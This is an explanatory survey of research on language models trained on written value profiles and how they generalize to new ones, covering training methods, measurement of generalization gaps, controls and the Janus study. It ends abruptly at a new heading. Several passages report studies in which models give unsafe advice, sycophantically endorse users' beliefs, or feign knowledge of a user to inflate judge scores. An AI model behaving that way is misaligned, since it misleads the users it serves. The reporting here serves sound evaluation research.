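# How language models trained on value profiles generalize to new profiles

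## Value profiles, and the ways a profile can be new

A value profile is a description, in ordinary language, of what someone wants a language model's answers to respect or favour. (A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next.) That person may be the user or an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on top of the model. Profiles exist because many requests have no single best answer. If two people ask which shampoo to buy, one may care about price while the other refuses to buy products tested on animals, and a model that treats both alike will serve at least one of them badly. Several research groups have therefore trained models on large collections of profiles, hoping that the models will learn to follow new ones. Whether they do depends largely on how a profile is new, and it can be new in at least five ways.

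A short value profile might read: "Be brief. Assume I know no chemistry. Put animal welfare before cost." This profile has three clauses, or separable demands. Only the clause about animals expresses a value in the everyday sense; the others concern style and background knowledge. Researchers differ on how broadly they define "value". Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, count any describable quality of a good answer, including conciseness as well as morality, and trained their Janus model on such profiles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use a narrower definition based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values. They score each person with a 57-item questionnaire, and one version of their prompt gives every value a label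 ranging from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority". Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, have a language model infer a person's profile from a sample of their past ratings, so the person doesn't have to supply it.

### How the profile comes to shape the answer

A value profile is usually given to the model in the system message, a text that comes before the user's request and governs how the model should behave. Many models have a separate input field for this message, and according to *IHEval* (2025), developers typically use it to set the model's role, task, output format and safety rules. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rough consensus that the system message applies throughout the conversation and overrides later messages that contradict it. The paper also points out that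 no code enforces this precedence. The model learns it from examples, so a system message instruction such as "Be brief" has only as much force as training has given to text in that position.

The trained model gives *p*(answer | profile, request), the probability of an answer given the profile and the request. If a model ignores profiles, this equals *p*(answer | request). Training has to make the probabilities depend on the profile, so that answers that fit the profile become more likely.

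The training data is a set of triples, each with a profile, a request and an answer. One triple might pair the profile above with the request "Which shampoo should I buy?" and the answer "Any from a brand with a no-animal-testing certificate. Expect to pay a little more." The same request should also appear with other profiles and other answers. If each request appeared with only one profile, the model could learn the answer from the request without using the profile. Often a larger model writes the answers. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), for instance, a strong "teacher" model estimates how a user with a given profile would respond, and its most probable output becomes the target. A student model trained on such targets learns the teacher's interpretation of the profile, including any mistakes.

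Two training methods recur in this literature. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model imitates the example answers. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives the standard objective, the negative log-likelihood of the completion, which for profiles becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid \text{profile}, \text{request}, a_{<t})$$

where $a_t$ is the answer's *t*-th token (a word or piece of a word) and $a_{<t}$ is everything before it. Making this number small means making the example answer more probable, token by token. SFT never shows the model a bad answer.

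Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, works on pairs. For each profile *v* and request *x* there is a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$, and the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(a^+ \mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid v,x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(a^- \mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid v,x)}\right)$$

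Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the one that SFT produced; σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1; and β sets how strongly the method penalizes drifting from the reference. Training aims to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have more weight in each update. Rejected answers are easy to find in profile training. Lee and colleagues use a good answer to the same request that was meant for a different profile, such as a cheerful paragraph on the cheapest shampoo in the shop. Because that answer's only fault is that it suits someone else, the contrast teaches the model to follow the profile rather than to improve general quality.

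A model that has gone through either procedure on many profiles is a profile-trained model.

### Five kinds of novelty

Researchers test a profile-trained model on held-out profiles, which are kept out of training. A held-out profile can still be very similar to the training profiles. It is out-of-distribution only if it differs from them in some stated respect, and specifying that respect takes most of the effort. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) makes the kind of shift between training and test data one of the five axes of its taxonomy. The table alters the shampoo buyer's profile once for each kind of novelty. Its last column matters as much as the profile, because whether a text is new depends on the model.

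| Kind of novelty | Altered profile | What training contained |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh profile of a familiar kind | Be brief. Assume I know no biology. Put animal welfare before cost. | All of these demands, freely mixed, but never this exact text |
| New combination of trained traits | Be brief. Assume I have a doctorate in chemistry. Put animal welfare before cost. | Profiles for brief answers and profiles of experts, but none that was both |
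| Value absent from training | Be brief. Assume I know no chemistry. Put small farmers' livelihoods before cost. | Nothing about farmers or their income |
| Unfamiliar wording | Two sentences, tops. Chemistry lost me at school. I'd sooner pay extra than have a rabbit suffer. | The same demands, always as plain commands |
| Conflicting clauses | Be brief. Assume I know no chemistry. Explain what every ingredient does. Put animal welfare before cost. | Only clauses that a single answer could satisfy together |

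A new profile is of a familiar kind if it comes from the same process as the training profiles. For example, Sorensen and colleagues split their raters into two equal groups, train on one group's profiles and test on the other's. The test profiles describe new people using the same method.

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that the model learned separately or in other combinations. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) borrow an example from the philosophy of language, in which someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". They distinguish this ability from handling sequences longer than any in training. Profiles can also be new in length, for example with eight clauses when no training profile had more than four.

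This kind of novelty is unavoidable because training data cannot cover every possible profile. Ten yes-or-no traits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 profiles. A large dataset could include each of those once, but hardly with every sort of request. Each further trait doubles the count, so the nineteen values on Schwartz's list give 524,288 profiles, and thirty traits give over a billion. Rankings like "animal welfare before cost" allow even more, since ten values can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Covering every pair of traits takes far fewer profiles. With ten yes-or-no traits, six well-chosen profiles can cover all four on-off combinations of every pair. A profile can therefore be new even if every pair of settings in it appeared in training, so a test of new combinations means little until someone has checked which pairs the training data contained.

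A value missing from profile training is rarely new to the model. Its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of general text, included text about small farmers and may well have included the fact that many shampoos contain derivatives of palm oil. But the model has seen no examples in which a profile mentions farmers and the answer changes accordingly.

A profile can be new only in its wording, while the values it describes stay the same. The prompts in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) show how much the wording can vary. The same value appears as a score of 6 on a six-point scale, as the sentence "You value" followed by its name, and as a multiple-choice question with "Strongly agree" already filled in. Hupkes and colleagues call the underlying principle substitutivity, which holds that replacing a part with a synonym should not change the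 meaning of the whole.

Conflict differs from the other four because it can leave the right answer itself in doubt. Some conflicts are clear from the profile's text, as when the user wants both brevity and an account of every ingredient. Others appear only with a particular request. "Buy nothing tested on animals" and "never spend more than five pounds" conflict if the user asks for shampoo and the shop has none that meets both conditions. In Schwartz's theory, some conflict is inherent in human values, which he arranges in a circle with compatible values side by side and opposed ones far apart. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that no response can maximize all of these values at once. The clause "Put animal welfare before cost" helps resolve a conflict by ranking the two concerns, and a profile that included both without ranking them would be harder to follow.

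### What "unseen" leaves open

Papers on this subject often describe their test profiles as unseen, but they use the word to mean very different things. In *One Model for All* (2026), an unseen preference is a list of numerical weights, adding up to one, that did not occur in training. The training set did include the extremes, where a single objective takes all the weight, so the test measures interpolation between known endpoints, as the paper openly acknowledges. A model could pass this test perfectly and still be unable to handle a profile containing a value absent from training, such as concern for small farmers.

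A text profile can also be new in wording but familiar in content. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the term "semantic duplicate" for a training item that matches a test item in substance but shares little of its wording. In the coding and reasoning problems they study, the usual filters miss these duplicates because they look for shared strings. Profiles are at least as vulnerable to this problem. Suppose the training data contain "Keep it short. I never studied chemistry. Animals matter more to me than price." The shampoo buyer's profile shares hardly a phrase with that text and would pass a string check as unseen, but a model that followed it would have shown only that it can handle a paraphrase. Lee and colleagues check the novelty of their test messages with ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences,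 so a low score is good evidence that the text is new but weak evidence that it demands anything new of the model.

### Two accounts of what training teaches

On one account, a model that follows its training profiles has learned a general rule, "do what the description says". Pretraining would already have supplied the meanings of "brief" and "animal welfare", and fine-tuning would only have taught the model to act on them when they appear in a profile. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) proposes a similar view of instructions in general, that pretrained models may already hold a mapping from instructions to responses, which tuning then reveals.

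On the other account, the model has learned associations between phrases and styles of answer rather than a general idea of following a description. It would associate "be brief" with two-sentence answers and "animal welfare" with a remark about certified brands. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how such associations could arise. Developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each built for one purpose, and every chunk contains accidental patterns. If the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, the model may learn that formal language signals a request for code. The data demonstrate a behaviour but seldom show where it should not apply. Before profile training, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) raised the same suspicion about instruction tuning, where the likely shortcut was the format of the expected output.

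Good behaviour on the training profiles cannot distinguish the two accounts, since both imply it. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, point out that data never fully determine how a learner will treat cases outside them. In their toy task, a learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle both labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. A rule-based learner infers that colour determines the label, because both purple objects were feps despite their different shapes, and answers "dax". A learner that goes by overall similarity has no clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with a fep.

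Profiles work the same way. The two accounts make different predictions for some kinds of new profile, but on both accounts the model should do well on new profiles of a familiar kind. A lookup table that stored one style of answer per complete profile would fail even there, but the alternative to a general rule need not be that simple. High scores on such profiles are therefore almost no evidence for a general rule.

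A profile of a chemist with a doctorate who wants a brief answer can combine familiar traits in a new way. If the model has learned a rule for combining traits, it will write something short and technical. If it relies on associations, and every expert profile in training came with a long answer, the mention of a doctorate will make the answer longer despite the instruction "Be brief". This prediction depends on which traits appeared together in training. If traits were mixed freely, the effects of separate associations could add up to a result that looks the same as composition.

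When a value is absent from training, the type of error is better evidence than the score of whether the model learned the rule or only associations. A model that learned the rule should take farmers into account, though perhaps clumsily. A model that learned only associations should fall back on its default answer or on the nearest trained phrase, so a user who asked about farmers might get a recommendation for a brand that does not test on animals.

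A model that has learned the rule should do equally well with unfamiliar wording, provided it understands the paraphrase. Under the association account, performance should fall as the wording gets further from the training phrases. The drop need not be sharp, because neural networks respond in similar ways to near-synonyms, and "keep it short" may have the same effect as "be brief". The line about the rabbit is a better test because it mentions neither animal welfare nor cost.

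When a description contains incompatible demands, the rule "do what the description says" doesn't determine what the model should do. But it does predict that the model will be sensitive to any ranking in the text. If the clause is reversed to "Put cost before animal welfare", the recommendation should reverse too. If phrases merely trigger styles, the answer may barely change, because the reversed clause still contains the words "animal welfare". In that case, when two clauses conflict, the one with the stronger association from training should win, whichever the user ranked first.

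A learner that has a rule also makes characteristic errors. Children who have learned to add "-ed" say "goed", and Hupkes and colleagues treat such overgeneralization as a sign that the learner has a rule. A model would make the equivalent error if it obeyed "Be brief" when the user asked for a complete tenancy agreement.

A model need not generalize the same way for every value. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the contrast as a continuum, and a model could quite possibly apply something like a rule to brevity, which thousands of training profiles mention alongside all sorts of other values, while relying on associations for animal welfare.

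## How to measure a generalization gap

Suppose a profile-trained model scores 80 out of 100 on familiar profiles and 60 on new ones. The raw gap is 20 points. Some or all of that gap may arise because the new items are harder, rather than because the profiles are new. For example, an answer about palm oil that puts small farmers first requires some knowledge of where palm oil comes from, and a model could lack that knowledge even if farmers had appeared in every training profile.

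Researchers can check whether the new items are harder by giving the same items, profiles included, to the model from before profile training. If that model scores 50 on the familiar profiles and 40 on the new ones, the 10-point drop is a fair estimate of how much harder the new items are, because it hadn't trained on either set.

| | Familiar profiles | New profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
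| Before profile training | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| After profile training | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Gain from training | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The adjusted gap is the raw gap minus the drop before training, here 20 − 10 = 10 points. The carry-over share is the gain on new profiles divided by the gain on familiar ones, here 20/30, so two thirds of the gain carries over. With *F* and *N* for the trained model's scores on familiar and new profiles, and $F_0$ and $N_0$ for its scores before training,

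$$\text{adjusted gap} = (F - N) - (F_0 - N_0), \qquad \text{carry-over share} = \frac{N - N_0}{F - F_0}$$

The adjusted gap and the share of the gain that carries over can rank models differently. A lightly trained model that gains 6 points on familiar profiles and 1 on new ones has an adjusted gap of 5, half that of the model in the table, but only a sixth of its gain carries over to new ones. The share also becomes unreliable when the gain on familiar profiles is small. If that gain is 3 points and the sampling error is 2, almost any share is possible.

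### Matching models on familiar profiles

Generalization gaps are hard to compare when some models do better than others on familiar profiles. The clearest evidence comes from a related problem. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to show a single persona, or consistent pattern of behaviour, which was either giving unsafe advice or sycophantically endorsing whatever the user believed. They trained each model on one subject, such as medicine, then counted how often the persona appeared in answers on that subject and on others, such as cooking or home repairs.

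Across models and training settings, the two rates fell close to a straight line after a probit transform:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{familiar}})$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. With an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 0.6, a familiar rate of 84% gives 0.6, which converts back to about 73%, and a familiar rate of 97.7% gives 1.2, or about 88%.

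The raw gaps in these two cases are about 11 and 9 points. For a model with a familiar rate of 60%, the same line predicts 56% on new subjects, a gap of 4 points. Comparing raw gaps would make this weakly trained model appear to generalize best, even though all three models lie on the same line and differ only in how thoroughly they learned the persona.

Comparing models that have the same familiar score is safer. Mukherjee and colleagues did this to test whether unsafe advice spreads less when training changes only a network's last three layers rather than its first three. They paired runs whose familiar rates differed by at most two percentage points. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the unsafe rate on new subjects by a median of about 2 points. Among pairs in which both runs had learned the persona well, with familiar rates of at least 50%, the median difference was 28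 points. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved models along the line.

This relation is only suggestive for value profiles, because the models learned one fixed persona with no profile in the prompt and were tested on new subject areas rather than new profiles. The line's predictions are also imprecise. When the researchers fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, as large as the adjusted gap in the table. But matching doesn't depend on the line, because a researcher can save copies of a model at several stages of profile training and compare copies that have equal familiar scores.

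### Checking that the profile made the difference

A model may answer well for a new profile without using the profile. The simplest check is to withhold the profile and see whether the score falls, as Lee and colleagues did with Janus. But the fall can overstate how much the profile helps. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a system to sort news articles into 15 categories using six items from a user's history. These histories are not written value profiles, but the logic of the test is the same. Hiding the history at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, but a separate model trained without any histories came within 2.3 points of the full system. About half of the apparent benefit was therefore damage from removing an input the system had learned to use. A fairer baseline is a model trained on the same requests and answers without profiles.

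Another check is to swap in a different user's profile. In the same experiment, a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. This drop may overstate personalization, because other users' histories also cover other topics. With only the articles' category labels and no text, swapping users still lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. A similar user's history lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and a synthetic history, assembled from other people's articles to match the original's topics, lowered it by 0.9.

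The choice of swap also changes the apparent generalization gap, and a random swap can hide most of a model's failure to generalize. Romanova and colleagues repeated the tests on users kept out of training. The advantage of a user's own history over a random one was 11.0 points for users seen in training and 7.9 for unseen users, so nearly three quarters of it survived. Against a similar user's history, the advantage shrank from 3.2 points to 0.65, and the data are consistent with no advantage for unseen users.

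With written profiles, the closest possible swap changes a single clause. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) does the equivalent for simulated survey respondents by changing one field of a description (gender, job role or education) and running the model again. It also reruns unchanged descriptions to measure how much answers vary by chance. Reversing the shampoo buyer's ranking is a single-clause swap, and it should change the answers more than rerunning the same profile does.

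A model can also do worse with the wrong profile than with none, which makes the right profile look useful by comparison. Romanova and colleagues' system was about 5 points less accurate with a random history than with no history. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by combining the two controls. Its method compares each item in a user's history with a similar item from someone else, but credits the item for the difference only if the model does better with the whole profile than with no profile.

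Swapping profiles can also show whether the presence of any profile changes behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measures how often models agree with users when they shouldn't. Adding the user's own profile raised that rate by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question. Another person's profile raised it by only 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant, so the content of the profile mattered and not just the extra text.

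The same result is also a reason to test behaviour that the profile should not affect. The answer to an arithmetic question, for example, should not depend on whether the user cares about animals. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user whose stored profile mentions a love of lively gatherings and who then asks for help with a moody cat. A model may bring up the gatherings in its answer, because language models tend to reuse whatever is in their context. Personalization can also make a model worse more generally. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, ran their personalized models on standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and age bias, and found small losses with every method they tried.

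Paraphrasing the profile shows whether a result depends on particular phrases. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) ask that any improvement persist under reasonable rewordings. They also point out that holding out new questions tests a different ability from holding out new groups of people. If a profile experiment changes the requests and the profiles together, the experimenter can't tell which change caused a drop.

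The last control is to measure how close each test profile is to its nearest neighbour in the training set. Matching shared strings misses paraphrases, so the measure should also compare meaning, for instance through embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The researcher can then remove the closest matches and see whether the result holds. Romanova and colleagues did this for overlap between test articles and the histories supplied with them. After they removed the closest 9.7% of test articles, swapping in a similar user's history made results 3.7 points worse, compared with 3.6 before, so near-duplicates did not explain the effect.

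### Movement and fidelity

All of these controls can confirm that a profile changes the answers, and the answers may still be wrong for the person described. Wu and Bodhwani call any such change movement, and reserve fidelity for movement toward independent evidence of what the people in question prefer. When that evidence is a distribution of human answers, they propose

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

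Here $P_H^g$ is the distribution of answers from people in group *g*, $P_0$ is the model's distribution without a profile, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution with a profile describing the group, and *D* measures the distance between two distributions. A positive value means the profile brought the model's distribution closer to the group's.

Suppose that 70% of shoppers who say they care about animal welfare choose a certified shampoo over a cheaper one. Without a profile, a model recommends the certified brand 40% of the time. With one, it does so 95% of the time. When there are only two options, a common choice of *D* (total variation distance) is just the difference between the percentages, so

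$$\Delta_g = 0.30 - 0.25 = 0.05$$

The recommendations moved 55 points but ended up only 5 points closer to what the shoppers choose. This would score as a large success on a withheld-profile test.

This kind of exaggeration could carry over very well to new profiles. A model might learn to shift its answers as far as possible toward whatever values a profile mentions, including values absent from its training data. Its gap in movement would then be small, but its gap in fidelity could be large. Including survey questions on which the groups barely differ can help detect this, since a faithful model should hardly change its answers to them.

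The formula suits groups better than individuals. A single user's profile has no distribution of answers to match, and "Put animal welfare before cost" doesn't specify how much extra the shampoo buyer would pay. The natural evidence for an individual is the user's own judgment.

### One model as author, teacher and judge

Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper alternative is to have one strong language model write the profiles, write the ideal answers and score the results as the LLM judge. But a student model trained on those answers will learn the strong model's misreadings of a profile, and the judge won't mark them down because it misreads the profile in the same way. For example, if the strong model treats "Put animal welfare before cost" as a request to mention a certificate, it will give full marks to a student that has learned to mention one. The test profiles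 will also resemble the training profiles in phrasing and emphasis, which makes them less new than they appear. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes the bias from writing the test from the bias from judging it, and notes that the two may compound when one model does both.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a teacher model favors its own student when it acts as judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student on each set of answers, and let the teachers judge contests between the students. Their leakage score is the relative amount by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of contests under its own teacher and 40% under the other teacher, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. For small students of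 GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with SFT and 5.2% with DPO, where the teachers only chose between pairs of answers. The problem is common, but the score was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama.

*Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a judge's higher scores for its own work can reflect real quality, and that many measurements of bias fail to separate quality from bias. The same may be true when a judge favours its own student. The leakage experiment largely avoids this objection because both judges see the same answers, so a student that is truly better should win under either. Style seems to account for much of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, in a later run with a newer Gemini judge, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was also stronger on subjective questions than on mathematical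 ones, which is a concern for anyone scoring adherence to values.

Leakage can distort the carry-over share without changing the adjusted gap. Suppose the judge adds 10 undeserved points to every score of the trained model in the table, on both familiar and new profiles. The model's true scores are then 70 and 50. The adjusted gap is still 10 points, but the true gains from training are 20 points on familiar profiles and 10 on new ones, so the carry-over share is one half instead of two thirds. A judge from an unrelated model family reduces this risk, though it may have its own biases.

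### How far to trust an LLM judge

Some studies find that LLM judges agree closely with people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones for their users, the judge matched human annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* reports 90% agreement with the human majority over 419 pairs of answers and a kappa of 0.80.

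Other results are much worse. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) drew user attributes from real conversations and had three annotators compare personalized answers with generic ones. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic version. Every LLM judge gave higher ratings than the humans did, and even the best judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37. The human raters correlated with one another at just 0.325, so ordinary disagreement about taste explains part of the mismatch, but not why the judges all erred in the same direction. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked users themselves about personalized research reports and found that four LLM judges predicted their satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common response.

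The studies probably differ so much because they set the judges different tasks. It is much easier to check whether an answer meets a stated criterion than to tell whether a particular person would like it. The annotators behind the 90% figure were computer science graduate students who read someone else's profile, so their agreement with the judge shows that both interpreted the text in the same way. That may be enough for "Be brief", but it is weaker evidence for "Put animal welfare before cost", where the profile's owner may have something more specific in mind. People also struggle to judge what someone else would like. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), agreement between humans and LLM judges fell from about 90% on ordinary prompts to 50% on a small sample of personalized ones, while agreement among the humans fell from 94% to 40%.

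Judges can also give high personalization scores to responses that only pretend to know the user. Spohn and colleagues told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. On a ten-point scale, its personalization score rose from 1.9 to 8.9 when the judge had no user profile, and from 4.9 to 5.5 when the judge had one. General quality also affected the scores. A large model scored 4.9 on fit to the profile and a small one scored 3.4, although neither had seen the profile. If profile training improves a model's writing in general, a judge like this will score the improvement as better adherence to new profiles.

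They fix this by scoring one trait at a time and making the user want the opposite of each trait half the time. On the ten-point scale, a score of *s* for persuasiveness becomes 11 − *s* for a user who dislikes persuasion. Answers that ignore the user should then average 5.5, regardless of the judge's biases. In their check, four sets of answers written without user information all averaged within about 2% of 5.5. The same method can be used with value profiles wherever a clause has a sensible opposite.

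The rubric a judge uses can affect the results more than the model does. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same 547,156 answers with two rubrics for spotting unsafe advice. The first classed 25.4% of the answers as unsafe and the second 4.3%. The slopes relating results on familiar subjects to results on new ones were broadly similar under both rubrics, but differences in percentage points were much smaller under the second. On home-repair questions, models trained on bad medical advice gave unsafe answers 34 to 96 points more often than models trained on good advice under the first rubric, and at most 10 points more often under the second. A 10-point gap in one paper and a 20-point gap in another may therefore differ only because the papers used different rubrics.

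## New profiles of a familiar kind

The claim that training on varied profiles teaches a model to follow unseen ones comes largely from Janus, a model Lee and colleagues trained in 2024. Most open models then were trained with one stock system message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". In early experiments, these models adapted poorly to preferences written in the system message, while proprietary models handled them adequately. Lee and colleagues suspected that the stock message was the cause, so they trained Janus on nearly 200,000 different messages and tested it on 921 new ones.

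### Building Janus

The researchers started with 1.27 million requests from five public datasets. They removed duplicates, drew a sample of 100,000 and discarded requests whose wording already assigned the model a role, which left 65,653.

Next they wrote 107 values by hand and arranged them in a hierarchy of four dimensions (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness) and 18 subdimensions. Most of the values, such as "funny" and "bullet points", concern how a response is written. Only two values fall under the morality subdimension.

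For each request, GPT-4 Turbo was given a random selection of the handwritten values as examples and generated a new set of four preferences to suit the request, one per dimension. It did this three times per request, turned each set into a one-paragraph system message, and wrote an ideal answer for each message. The dataset, called the Multifaceted Collection, has 196,956 distinct system messages containing 797,904 distinct value descriptions. Janus is Mistral 7B, a small open model, after supervised fine-tuning on the whole collection.

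The test messages come from a similar procedure. For example, two of them accompany a request to identify whether sunlight filling a room caused its curtains to open or the reverse. One message describes a mentor in clear, logical thought who watches for bias. The other describes a physics tutor who can explain how a simple act like opening the curtains leaves a room bathed in sunlight, and who makes no assumptions about the user's living conditions. The tutor's message nearly gives away the answer. It is also much narrower than the shampoo buyer's profile, which would apply to almost anything that person asked. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each of these messages for a specific request.

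### The 921 test items

For the test, Lee and colleagues took 315 requests from five existing benchmarks, excluding any that appeared in the training data. GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages for each request. For each message, it also wrote a reference answer and four scoring rubrics, one per dimension. Nine annotators checked the 945 items. They rated 70% of the reference answers as good and 6.3% as poor, while the other 23.7% answered the request but did not follow the system message. They also found that 22.8% of the rubrics did not properly address the message. The researchers removed only 24 items, so most of the flawed ones stayed in the test.

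Student annotators compared Janus's answers with those of three other models. Janus won or tied 75.2% of the time against Mistral 7B Instruct (Mistral's own general-purpose fine-tune), 72.4% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% against GPT-4. A tie counted only if both answers were good. Ties made the most difference against GPT-4, which Janus beat outright 57.9% of the time. Each figure is based on 315 comparisons, with a sampling error of about 5 points either way, so Janus's lead over Mistral 7B Instruct is too large to be explained by sampling error.

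An LLM judge that scored responses from 1 to 5 produced similar results. Janus averaged 4.17, Mistral 7B Instruct 3.93, GPT-4 4.10 and GPT-4 Turbo 4.35. A version of Janus also trained with DPO averaged 4.24.

The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which had also written the profiles and the training answers, so these scores are open to the leakage that Li and colleagues measured between teachers and their students. The human comparisons avoid the biased judge but not the whole problem, because the annotators saw GPT-4 Turbo's reference answer and Janus had learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo. Janus's answers were also longer than its rivals' and close in length to the reference answers. Lee and colleagues reply that Janus also beats Mistral 7B Instruct on a general benchmark that corrects for length, but that benchmark has no profiles, so it doesn't measure how much length helped on the 921 items.

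The test messages' overlap with the training messages, measured by ROUGE-L, averages 0.17 and never exceeds 0.28. Preferences written for the same training request overlap more, at about 0.21. Low overlap shows only that the texts are new, although Lee and colleagues conclude that the test contains unseen preferences. The same model wrote both sets along the same four dimensions, and the training data contains almost 800,000 value descriptions, so almost every demand in the test must have a close relative there. Janus's results are therefore evidence about new profiles of a familiar kind. They also give no generalization gap, raw or adjusted, because every test message is new and there is no score on profiles seen in training to compare with.

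### How much of the gain depends on reading the profile

Lee and colleagues trained four versions of the model on the same requests, always with GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher. They varied whether the answers suited a particular profile and what message came with them.

| Answers in training | Message in training | Score on the 921 items (1 to 5) | MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally helpful | None | 3.88 | 7.41 |
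| Generally helpful | Stock message | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| Tailored to a profile | None | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Tailored to a profile | The profile | 4.17 | 7.74 |

Training on tailored answers with their profiles raises the score by 0.29 over training on ordinary helpful answers. Of that gain, 0.13 appears even when the profiles are hidden during training, so nearly half of it does not depend on learning to connect a profile with an answer. Without the profiles, the training data contains three different answers to the same request and nothing to explain why they differ. The model can still learn what the tailored answers have in common, which probably includes more detail and more careful explanation.

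The other 0.16 may also include some gain in general helpfulness, since scores on MT-Bench, which tests general helpfulness without profiles, rise at the same step from 7.61 to 7.74. Conversely, part of the 0.13 may be profile following, since pretraining may have enabled the model trained without profiles to make some use of them at test time. The split is therefore rough. Both parts are small compared with the effect of ordinary instruction tuning. The pretrained Mistral 7B scores 2.23, and training on generally helpful answers alone raises this to 3.88.

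Lee and colleagues are more favourable, arguing that a model struggles to learn personalized answers unless the preferences behind them are spelled out. They point out that the version with both tailored answers and profiles scores best on both tests. The order of the scores supports their conclusion, but the differences are small, which suggests that the 921 items don't measure the effect well.

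In a second experiment, which supports the same conclusion, the researchers hid the system message from Janus at test time and graded its answers as before. Its score fell only slightly, as did GPT-4 Turbo's, while the scores of Mistral 7B and its Instruct version fell much more. Lee and colleagues interpret this as robustness, because Janus writes good answers with or without a system message. That is useful in a product, but it undermines the measure. If an answer written without the profile scores almost as well as one written with it, most of the score has little to do with following the profile.

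There are several likely reasons. GPT-4 Turbo chose preferences to suit each request, so a model that has seen many such pairs can often guess the preferences in the hidden message. A question about Python, for instance, tends to be paired with preferences for clear code and for answers that assume basic programming knowledge. Almost any good answer would meet other preferences, such as accuracy or cultural sensitivity. The judge also compares each answer with a reference answer worth full marks, though nearly a quarter of those references did not follow the message.

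The size of the fall is not a reliable measure of profile use either. By that measure, Mistral 7B Instruct would rely on profiles more than Janus does, which is hard to believe. The messages probably gave the weaker models general guidance on writing a good answer, which Janus no longer needed.

The test set could support a stricter check, because it has three messages for every request. An answer written for the physics tutor could be graded against the rubrics for the logic mentor, and a model that follows profiles should lose marks. Lee and colleagues don't report this check, but they do report the textual overlap between a model's three answers to the same request. Janus's answers overlap least, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.23, against 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. They read this as an ability to vary the answer with the profile. However, overlap measures how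 much the answers vary, not how well they fit the profiles, and GPT-4 Turbo gets the highest score even though its answers vary least of the three. Some of the variation in Janus's answers is also due to chance, since they were sampled at a setting that produces different text on every run.

### Fresh principles for a reward model

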